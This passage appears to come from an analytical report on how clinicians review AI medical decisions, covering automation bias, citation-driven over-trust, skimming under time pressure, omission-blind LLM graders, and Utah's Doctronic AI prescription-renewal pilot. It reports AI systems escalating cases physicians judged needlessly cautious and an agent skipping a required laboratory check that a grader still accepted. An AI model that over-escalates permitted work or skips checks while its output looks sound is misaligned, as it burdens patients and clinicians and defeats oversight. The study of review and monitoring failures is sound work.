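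An experiment can separate the two reviewers by asking clinicians to answer alone, showing them the model's answer, and letting them change their minds. Cases where the clinician and the model agree from the start reveal little about reliance. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, therefore use two measures, devised by Schemmer and colleagues, that count only disagreements in which one side is right:

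$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{clinician changes to the model's right answer}}{\text{clinician wrong at first, model right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{clinician keeps their own right answer}}{\text{clinician right at first, model wrong}}$$

Ideally both measures would be 100%. A clinician who always defers to the model gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignores it gets the reverse.

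Reviewers can also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have dismissed right answers, or may not have asked the model the questions that would have produced them.

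### Before language models

Clinicians accepted wrong automated advice long before language models could write reasons for it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted false readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need. The article also cites a study in which wrong alerts in prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall.

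Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a category on the standard scale for breast images, supposedly suggested by an AI system. Sánchez reports that radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

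Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The radiologists saw no written rationale, so a suggestion alone seems to be enough to cause a good deal of over-trust. The exact amount is uncertain because every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of them these radiologists would have misread without one.

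### Advice with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

Half of the physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

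| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points. The gap was probably larger on the altered cases, because the averages appear to include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who received flawed advice would have averaged about 62% on the altered cases, 23 points below the comparison group.

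The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but some of it may have another cause. The trial compared physicians given wrong advice with physicians given correct advice, and no group worked without advice. Some physicians who missed a diagnosis after wrong advice might have missed it on their own, and their errors would widen the gap even if they hadn't trusted the advice. The trial is therefore good evidence that physicians do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but weaker evidence that they do worse with wrong advice than with none. A clinic would want to know whether they do before showing its reviewers a recommendation.

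Every participant had taken the training course, so the trial cannot show whether the training failed or whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### Errors the doctor would have made anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a trial in Spain that addressed the missing comparison. Thirteen family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, 260 in total, while an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and listed likely diagnoses. The doctor could see the list in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the assistant still produced a list, but the doctor did not see it.

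The researchers could therefore count how often doctors arrived at the assistant's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. The table compares the doctor's first diagnosis with the assistant's leading suggestions. The second row is based on the assumption that the suggestion was right in every consultation where the researchers did not count it as wrong.

| | Suggestions shown | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
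| Doctor's diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Doctor's diagnosis matched a right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Most of the 57% was probably shared error, though without the hidden suggestions it would have looked like serious over-trust. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases, and the assistant had only what the doctor and patient said to go on, so a doctor who pursued the wrong disease may have led the assistant to it as well.

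The difference was about 16 percentage points before adjustment and 17.0 after (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so it could be due to chance. Cusacovich and colleagues call it a possible sign of over-reliance, which seems fair.

In the second row, seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points when the suggestion was right and 16 points when it was wrong, so there is little indication that the doctors could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They still benefited overall, because the assistant was right more often than not. After adjustment, the share of consultations in which at least one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6%.

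In the easiest quarter of cases, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the assistant. That would matter for prescription renewals, which are mostly easy. But the researchers defined easy cases as those that unassisted doctors got right. The easy group therefore probably includes some cases where those doctors were lucky, which would make the assisted doctors look worse by comparison.

The consultations also took 10.7% longer with the assistant, an extra 35 seconds on average. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

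### Citations that look supportive

A citation should help a reviewer catch errors, since it points to something the reviewer can check. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, from August 2026, tested this with CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and shows the passages it used.

Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its passages and rated whether each passage supported that answer. The researchers told them to rate the passages regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer.

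Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They followed right advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. If they had always deferred, these figures would have been 100% and 0%.

The averages hide a large difference, though. The table divides the disagreements by whether the physician had judged at least one passage supportive.

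| | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician took the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician gave up the right answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in about two-thirds of cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one, but they were very good at resisting a wrong answer when the passages looked unhelpful.

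Deferring to a supportive citation usually leads physicians to the right answer. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one passage supportive, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. Physicians may therefore find it hard to stop deferring. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the dangerous passages are those about the right disease or drug that do not establish the particular answer.

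If the lisinopril rationale linked to the clinic's protocol, the linked passage would be of this kind. It would cover the right drug and mention potassium tests, so a hurried reviewer could easily count it as support without checking the test's age against the protocol's twelve-month limit.

The evidence that citations *cause* over-trust is much weaker than it looks in the table. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously. Deference could then have produced the higher ratings, rather than the reverse. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign good, irrelevant and contradictory citations to right and wrong answers, an experiment Chanda and colleagues call for.

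The numbers are also small. CORA was wrong while the physician was right in only 48 of the 736 decisions, and 23 of those had a passage that looked supportive. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% is about 47% to 83%. The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA, and some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look.

The study also highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. A real service would probably show the names, and a familiar name might well make a weak citation more persuasive.

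### Rationales and scores on their own

To learn how a rationale affects reviewers, researchers would have to keep the decision the same, change only the rationale, and count how often clinicians accept right and wrong decisions with each version. They could test the confidence score the same way. Few experiments do this with clinicians and language model output, so most of the evidence is indirect.

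In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), a study of an image model, Chanda and colleagues report greater trust and confidence as benefits. But more trust is an improvement only if the model is right, and more confidence can make a wrong diagnosis harder to correct. The paper cites a study in which radiologists deferred faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses when they saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model. It also cites an experiment in which people without medical expertise reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers had citations, even if the researchers had picked the citations at random. Random citations cannot support an answer, so their presence alone must have affected at least how much trust people reported.

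Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied written rationales in *Do I Trust the AI?*, in which 37 physicians scored and ranked case analyses by language models and other physicians. The physicians thought more highly of models that did better on standard medical tests, though each further gain in test results improved their opinion less. The study measured what physicians think of a model's reasoning, but not whether they would reject a wrong decision accompanied by good reasoning.

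*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, comes closest to testing the effect of displayed confidence. It used some of the same methods as the Pakistani trial, with errors planted in three of six cases. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

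So a warning can help, but the result does not apply directly to the confidence score in a decision record. The rating averaged ratings from three language models of different families, while a stored score often comes from the model that made the decision. The physicians also saw two cues at once, and either could have produced the gain. The diagnostic reasoning score averages the sound and altered cases, so it does not show whether physicians also became warier of correct advice.

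Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. ChatGPT did not make these mistakes, and there is no particular reason to expect three other models to make them. When a model makes a mistake on its own, the others may make the same one.

For a clinic, the important untested case is a wrong answer with a high confidence score. If a low score makes physicians more careful, a high one could plausibly make them less careful, and language models give high scores to many of their wrong answers. A clinic may be encouraging its reviewers to approve everything if the scores it displays barely differ between right and wrong answers.

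### Doctors' notes after a chatbot's report

One large trial appears to be evidence against this. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot took their medical history and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

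The researchers then looked for signs that the specialists had adopted the chatbot's conclusions. They trained a program to distinguish notes about patients who had used the chatbot from those about patients who had not, with 876 notes in all. Its F1 score was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, which is about what tossing a coin would have given for that mix of notes. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ detectably either. Tao and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not adopt the chatbot's text directly.

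In the trial, the researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone to prevent them from pasting it into their notes. A clinic worried about copied text could do something similar.

But a doctor can believe a wrong diagnosis without copying a word. If 5% of the reports had suggested a wrong diagnosis and the specialists had accepted all of them, about 29 of the 576 notes on chatbot patients would have contained an error in the specialist's own words. A program that searches for general differences between two large sets of notes would probably miss those errors.

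To measure error detection, the researchers would have had to identify the wrong reports and check what the specialists did with them. Instead, they compared the reports with the specialists' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had written no diagnosis to compare. When the notes did include a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's at least 92% of the time. That could mean the reports were good or that the specialists followed them, and the trial's data don't show which.

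### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians did so as well as laypeople, and their deference was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first.

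Experiments also commonly have reviewers answer before seeing the AI's advice, but usually to measure reliance, so they don't show how much this order helps. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about triage and treatment, and then reconsidered their answers with advice from GPT-4. None of them saw the advice first, so the study could not compare the two orders.

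In the dermatology study, physicians still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one seemed to have support, even though they always answered first. They also kept a wrong answer in about a third of the cases where CORA had the right one. Committing to an answer first might make people slower to accept a correction, but the study didn't test any other order.

In the lisinopril case, a reviewer who first made their own decision from the stored inputs would see how old the potassium test was before reading that the result was normal. They would still need the full chart to find the hospital's letter.

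Deciding first may also help reviewers keep the skill they need to disagree. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began to use AI routinely. The study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have caused the drop. Still, a reviewer who only approves drafts gets little practice at making the decision.

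The main drawback of deciding first is the extra time. Suppose a clinic reviews 200 flagged renewals containing 30 errors, and deciding first adds three minutes to each review, or 10 hours in total. If reviewers then catch 70% of the errors instead of 60%, they catch three more, with more than three hours of extra work for each. As with a higher cut-off, the extra time makes most sense for high-risk drugs.

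This arrangement is harder to apply to replies to patients' messages, because a clinician who has to write a reply before reading the model's draft gains nothing from the draft. It might work if the clinician first notes only the one or two things the reply must contain, such as "stop the tablets and get a blood test today", and then checks whether the draft contains them.

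## When reviewers read too little

*Under-reading* means missing what the record or chart shows because the reviewer skimmed it, skipped part of it or never opened it. A reviewer who doesn't trust the model might still approve the lisinopril renewal after reading two lines of the record, because 30 more renewals are waiting. Under-reading and over-trust can both lead a reviewer to approve an error, but they usually need different remedies.

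### Errors in drafted replies

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They were about equally bad at catching missing information and plainly wrong statements.

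Some of the physicians who missed a wrong statement may have read it and believed it, and others may have skimmed past it. The catch rate alone does not show how many did each.

Evidence from live services suggests that reviewers have little time to spare. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians in an NYU study replied about 20 seconds faster when they used a draft. If 20 seconds is 7% of the usual time, a reply normally takes nearly five minutes. A clinician who answers 40 messages a day (an assumed number) would save about 13 minutes, and spending 20 more seconds checking each draft would cancel that saving.

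*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

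Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. The analysis found that AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context and could add to clinicians' editing work.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes two ways a draft can fail. The clinician may spend so long improving it that it saves no time, or may send poor text without editing it. A clinician who is short of time can avoid the first failure mainly by editing less, which risks the second.

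### One reviewer's day

Even a good draft takes time to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports for patients with long-term illnesses. The physicians changed only about 8.3% of the content and found no serious safety problems. But they rated the time saved at 4.79 out of 10, where 5 meant no better than writing the report themselves, which usually took at least 15 minutes.

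Zhang and colleagues attribute this to responsibility, because a physician who is liable for every sentence has to check each one, however good the draft is. The study is small, and the physicians estimated the time instead of measuring it. Still, a clinic that plans its staffing around large time savings may force its reviewers to skim.

The numbers are worse for renewals. If the clinic with 5,000 renewals a month requires approval before each one goes out, one reviewer has six hours to check about 240 renewals each working day. At an error rate of 5%, 12 of them would be wrong. These figures are all assumptions, as are the minutes and catch rates in the table.

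| What the reviewer does | Minutes per renewal | Time for all 240 | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the rationale | 0.5 | 2 hours | 10% |
| Compares the rationale with the stored inputs | 1.5 | 6 hours | 40% |
| Also opens the full chart | 4 | 16 hours | 80% |

Six hours gives a reviewer just enough time to compare every rationale with its inputs, which would catch 4.8 of the 12 errors on average. The reviewer might notice how old the lisinopril patient's blood test was, but would never see the hospital's letter.

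The reviewer could instead open 90 full charts, made up of the 48 in the lowest-scoring fifth of renewals and a random 42 of the others. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the lowest-scoring fifth contains 60% of the errors. Those 48 charts would contain 7.2 errors, and the other 42 would contain about one more. At a catch rate of 80%, the reviewer would find 6.6 errors.

Reviewers therefore catch more errors by reading fewer charts but reading each one properly, if the assumptions are right. If a quick comparison with the inputs caught more than 55% of errors, checking all 240 charts that way would be better. Reading fewer charts also means that 150 renewals a day go out with no review. A clinic would have to admit this instead of having someone click "approve" on them.

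### Records that are too long

A longer rationale gives the reviewer more to check in the same amount of time, and the longest rationales may be the most likely to contain errors. On medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than twice as much before wrong answers as before right ones. Assuming six characters per word and a reading speed of 240 words per minute, a reviewer would need about two and a half minutes to read its reasoning for a right answer and more than five and a half minutes for a wrong one.

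In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find and explain the errors in a long reasoning text. Several complained that the text was too long and had no summary. Four said they could not trace conclusions back to the statements that supported them, partly because the model kept revising what it had written earlier.

The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a program that draws the reasoning as a diagram, marks suspicious steps in red and links each step to the ones it depends on. Sixteen people from a university tried it on a maths problem and a baseball question. They came from fields including finance, engineering and mathematics, and were not clinicians reviewing patients.

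In the baseball question, the model first wrote that it was unsure of a player's statistics, then repeated them as if they were established. Someone who read only the end would have seen no sign of doubt. The same could happen in a medical rationale with a dose limit that the model first marked as uncertain.

Participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. They liked it, but nobody did the same tasks with plain text for comparison, so the rating does not show that it helped them find more errors or find them faster. One participant said that working out the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

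*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared interactive layouts of a model's reasoning with ordinary text. People judged the reasoning more accurately and in less time with the interactive layouts, and a graph gave the best accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that layout alone can help, though a clinic would need to test it with its own records and reviewers.

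Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler layout that put each section of the report next to a chart of the data behind it. Physicians rated it 5.08 out of 10 for finding information, where 5 meant the same as their usual way of working, though the paper calls this a strong rating.

### Flaws in a chain of reasoning

People also miss flaws in a short text even when they are in no hurry. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 online workers in the United States, not clinicians. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

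The researchers started with sound reasoning and planted one of three flaws in most of the texts. For an *omission*, they deleted an important step and edited the text to hide the gap. For a *contradiction*, they reversed a claim so that it conflicted with the rest. For a *hallucination*, they added a plausible detail that was not in the picture or the description. In the lisinopril rationale, an omission might be leaving out the date of the blood test, a contradiction might be calling the potassium both normal and high, and a hallucination might be inventing a test from last month.

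Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Even 39.4% is probably an overestimate of how many participants noticed the omission, because 15.5% reported an error when there was none. Some of those who reported an error in a text with an omission may have been guessing or objecting to something else.

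Haste and boredom are unlikely explanations. Each participant judged only one text, the median time was 6.8 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under a minute. They also asked participants directly about errors, which reviewers using an approval screen in a busy clinic may not be asked to look for.

Park and colleagues suggest two reasons why omissions were the hardest to find. An omission leaves no phrase for a reader to point to, as a contradiction or an invented detail does. Readers may also supply the missing step themselves and assume that the model left it out because it was obvious. Some omissions may have been harmless for that reason, which would make the detection rate look worse than it was.

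Participants who missed a flaw trusted the reasoning almost as much as participants trusted sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale. Those who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave an average of 1.99. None of these averages is high. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant missed it and also gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other flaws.

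People may have trusted the model because they saw no flaw, or they may have looked less hard because they already agreed with the verdict. There is some evidence for the second explanation. When participants read reasoning that left something out, 31% reported an error if the verdict matched the standard answer for the scenario, compared with 48% if it did not.

Participants also reported errors in more of the texts written in a hesitant tone (50.4%) than in a confident one (40.5%). Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes readers less critical. They describe these figures as averages over the three flaws, but the reporting rates for those flaws average about 58%, so the figures seem to include the texts without flaws too. A confident tone may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as hidden some errors.

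### What a record leaves out

Clinicians may be better than online workers at noticing omissions. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught missing information about as often as false statements, perhaps because doctors know what a reply should contain. Fox and colleagues treat the comparison between clinicians and online workers as only indicative because the tasks were so different.

The omission is often a question that the patient should have been asked. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* examined AI-drafted replies from a service whose model had access to the patient's medicine list but not the clinic notes. Of 139 replies to general messages, 37.4% had a weakness in gathering information. Suppose the lisinopril patient writes that her legs feel weak. A kind, fluent draft about rest could easily leave out a question about an irregular heartbeat,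 and nothing in its wording would seem wrong.

An omitted check can be even harder to see. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions? (2026)* planted errors in the work of AI agents on clinical tasks. An automatic grader caught 91% of the planted errors but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. In 9 of 587 ordinary runs that the grader accepted, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the result that justified this. A renewal can also be right by luck, and its output field would look the same whether or not the model had checked the potassium.

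It is unclear how common omissions are. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors. Park and colleagues also found omissions to be the most common flaw in reasoning about pictures. But *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) found omissions in only 1.7% of GPT-4o's clinical reasoning texts and unsupported claims in 7.7%.

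The 1.7% may be too low because another language model did the counting. A clinical expert confirmed nearly all the omissions it reported, but that is little evidence of how many it missed, and language models seem particularly bad at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of asking a model to check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. They gave it pairs of notes, one complete and one with an error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the model scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, this fell to between 50% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

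The model detected omissions better when the researchers had it first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones, while the best of the ordinary methods flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. The new method still missed about three-quarters of the notes with omissions. Fox's company runs automated checks of this kind, so independent tests would be welcome.

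The same idea might help human reviewers. A screen for lisinopril renewals could have a fixed space for each required blood result and its date, so the reviewer could see when one was missing. However, Fox and colleagues tested models, not clinicians. The screen would also show the newest result only if the chart search could find scanned letters.

### Rare errors and needless flags

Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive as the model improves. The reviewer who opens 90 charts a day sees about eight errors. If a better model makes a tenth as many, the reviewer sees fewer than one a day and may approve everything for days at a time. In visual search, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Something similar seems likely to happen in chart review, although the drafting and reasoning studies above did not test it.

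Extra time may not help a reviewer much if they have stopped expecting to find errors. Shorter sessions or a change of task might help more. A clinic can also mix cases with known errors in with the real ones, so that reviewers have errors to find.

Automatic flags are another remedy, but they can also lead reviewers to read too little. When Park and colleagues also gave the flawed reasoning to models with a general question about errors, the models detected 31% of the omissions. A prompt aimed at omissions raised that to 90%, but the models then also flagged half of the sound texts.

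Suppose a clinic used a checker with those rates on its 240 daily renewals, and 12 of the rationales lacked something important. The checker would flag about 11 of those 12 and 114 of the other 228. More than nine in ten flags would be needless, and a reviewer who had dismissed dozens of them that day could easily dismiss the flag on the lisinopril renewal too.

ReasonDiag has the same problem. It found about 80% of the faulty steps in 13 reasoning texts, but on average only about 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. In one text only 5% were, mainly because the program misjudged an early step and then flagged the later steps that depended on it. Chen and colleagues argue that a false flag does less harm than a missed error because it takes only a moment to check. Their argument is reasonable for one reasoning text, but less so for a reviewer with 240 renewals to approve.

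### When a reviewer stops a correct decision

Skimming can also make a reviewer reject a correct decision. For example, a different patient's chart data might list a potassium test from 14 months ago and, below it, a normal one from last month. A reviewer who stops at the first line sees an out-of-date test and blocks a sound renewal. The patient then has to have an unnecessary repeat blood test and may run out of tablets.

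Wrong objections add up because most decisions are right. Park and colleagues' participants found fault with sound reasoning 15.5% of the time. If a reviewer objected to the 228 correct renewals at that rate, 35 patients a day would face a needless delay. If the same reviewer caught 39.4% of the 12 errors, they would stop about five. Clinicians reviewing familiar drugs would presumably do better than members of the public judging moral questions, but even with a false alarm rate of 3%, they would block about seven correct renewals a day.

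When reviewers disagree with an outcome, they may be more likely to report errors that aren't there. In the experiment, 4% of participants reported an error in sound reasoning when its verdict matched the standard answer, compared with 27% when the verdict differed. Similarly, a clinician who would have chosen a different drug might reject an acceptable renewal and wrongly fault the rationale.

A clinic that counted only the errors its reviewers caught could push them to reject more and mistake the result for better reading.

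### Under-reading or over-trust?

A clinic could find out which problem it has by giving its reviewers a set of past renewals with known errors. Some reviewers would work as usual, some would get twice as long, and some would have the usual time but see only the inputs, without the model's output, rationale or score. If reviewers catch more errors with extra time, they have been reading too little, and if they catch more with the model's answer hidden, they have been relying on the recommendation. Both could be true, and the clinic would need many errors in the set to measure either effect well.

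A log of which documents each reviewer opened, and for how long, would be easier to obtain but would give a rougher answer. A reviewer who never opened the hospital's letter needs more time, fewer charts or a screen that displays the letter. One who read the potassium result of 5.9 but still approved the renewal because the score was 0.94 needs to decide before seeing the model's decision. More reading time would probably not have helped the physicians in the dermatology study much, since they read the cited passages closely enough to rate them and still abandoned correct answers.

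Both remedies draw on the same limited reviewer time. If deciding first adds three minutes to each review, the reviewer with six hours can open about 51 charts instead of 90. They would get through the 48 flagged renewals and only about three of the others. To find as many errors as before, they would have to catch 91% of the errors in those charts instead of 80%.

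## Human review in services that treat patients, and the rules for it

Reviewing fewer prescription renewals saves clinicians time, and Utah is testing on real patients how far a service can reduce that review. Since about January 2026, people there have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 each through an AI system run by Doctronic, a telehealth company. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can try something new under supervision.

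### How a renewal works in Utah

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the photo against Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent medical events and blood tests.

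If the answers fit its guidelines, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and it must escalate cases that are complex or contain conflicting information. The list of about 190 medicines includes lisinopril but excludes controlled substances and injections.

Human review gets lighter in three phases.

| Phase | Renewals covered | What physicians review |
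|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 in each group of medicines | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | All later ones | 5–10% a month, after they have gone |

Phase three ends the routine review of each renewal but keeps a monthly sample. The signed agreement set the first threshold at 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, and only with the Office's approval. This change is sensible because 250 reviews of allergy tablets would reveal little about heart drugs. The numbers are still small, since by the rule of three, 250 reviews with no errors would be compatible with an error rate as high as about 1.2%.

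Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name in every phase. But the agreement protects physicians from professional discipline when their only involvement is being the named prescriber. From phase two on, the name therefore doesn't show that anyone read the request before the renewal went out. Pharmacists learn that an AI system produced the renewal, and they can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

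### What Doctronic has to record

In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promises to log "every decision point" and make the log available for review. The agreement does not list what each entry must contain. It does not mention a stored rationale or a confidence score, or require the log to identify the model version. Doctronic may well store all of these, but the state's published documents don't show that it does. They refer to "predetermined safety thresholds" for escalation without explaining what the system measures.

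The missing version field could matter because Doctronic plans to update its guidelines regularly and use clinical outcomes in training. The system that physicians check in phase one may differ from the one that renews prescriptions alone in phase three. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford similarly warns that a vendor can change a tool considerably after adoption without the level of scrutiny it first received.

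The agreement also exempts Doctronic's system from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Patients are well placed to notice when a record lists the wrong dose or leaves out a hospital visit, so the exemption removes an easy way to catch such errors.

It is also unclear what the reviewing physicians see. Under the agreement, they assess whether the renewal is clinically appropriate, whether the medication history is accurate, how well the system screened for drug interactions, and how good its symptom questions and reasoning were. To check the history, they would need to compare it with the pharmacy records or speak to the patient. The agreement does not specify whether they do either, or whether they read the whole conversation or a summary.

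Each month, Doctronic must send the state the number of requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each. It must also include excerpts from a random sample of cases, with personal details removed. Separate rates are useful because a single combined rate could hide poor performance on one kind of decision.

A second language model also checks all patient conversations for quality and safety. This check may catch invented facts, but in tests on clinical notes, models have done badly at noticing missing facts.

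### The first five months

The state's first detailed results cover five months in which physicians reviewed every case. According to TechTarget, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. The table converts these percentages into cases per 1,000.

| | All cases | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
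|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| System escalated | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought it too cautious) |
| Total | 1,000 | 848 | 152 |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%:

$$0.72\times0.91+0.28\times0.69\approx0.85$$

The high agreement rate is less impressive because most requests were suitable for renewal. If physicians would have renewed the 87 cases they thought the system had escalated needlessly, they considered renewal appropriate in 742 of every 1,000 cases. A system that recommended renewal for everyone would then have agreed with them 74% of the time.

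A needless escalation delays a renewal and takes up a physician's time. The state's Office reasonably wrote that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The 65 disagreements over recommended renewals are more worrying, because the physician wanted something else first, such as a laboratory result. The physician can wait for it in phase one, but in phases two and three the same prescriptions would already have gone to the pharmacy.

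Some of those 65 patients probably had normal results, so their renewals may have been right. A physician who asks for a blood test has found that information is missing, which doesn't necessarily mean the renewal was an error.

### Why agreement is not an error rate

Suppose the lisinopril patient had used Doctronic. The pharmacy records would show regular supplies of 20 mg tablets, and her answers might reveal nothing unusual. If so, the system would recommend renewal, and the physician would look at the same information and approve it. The state would count this as agreement in its figures, although her potassium had been dangerously high six weeks earlier.

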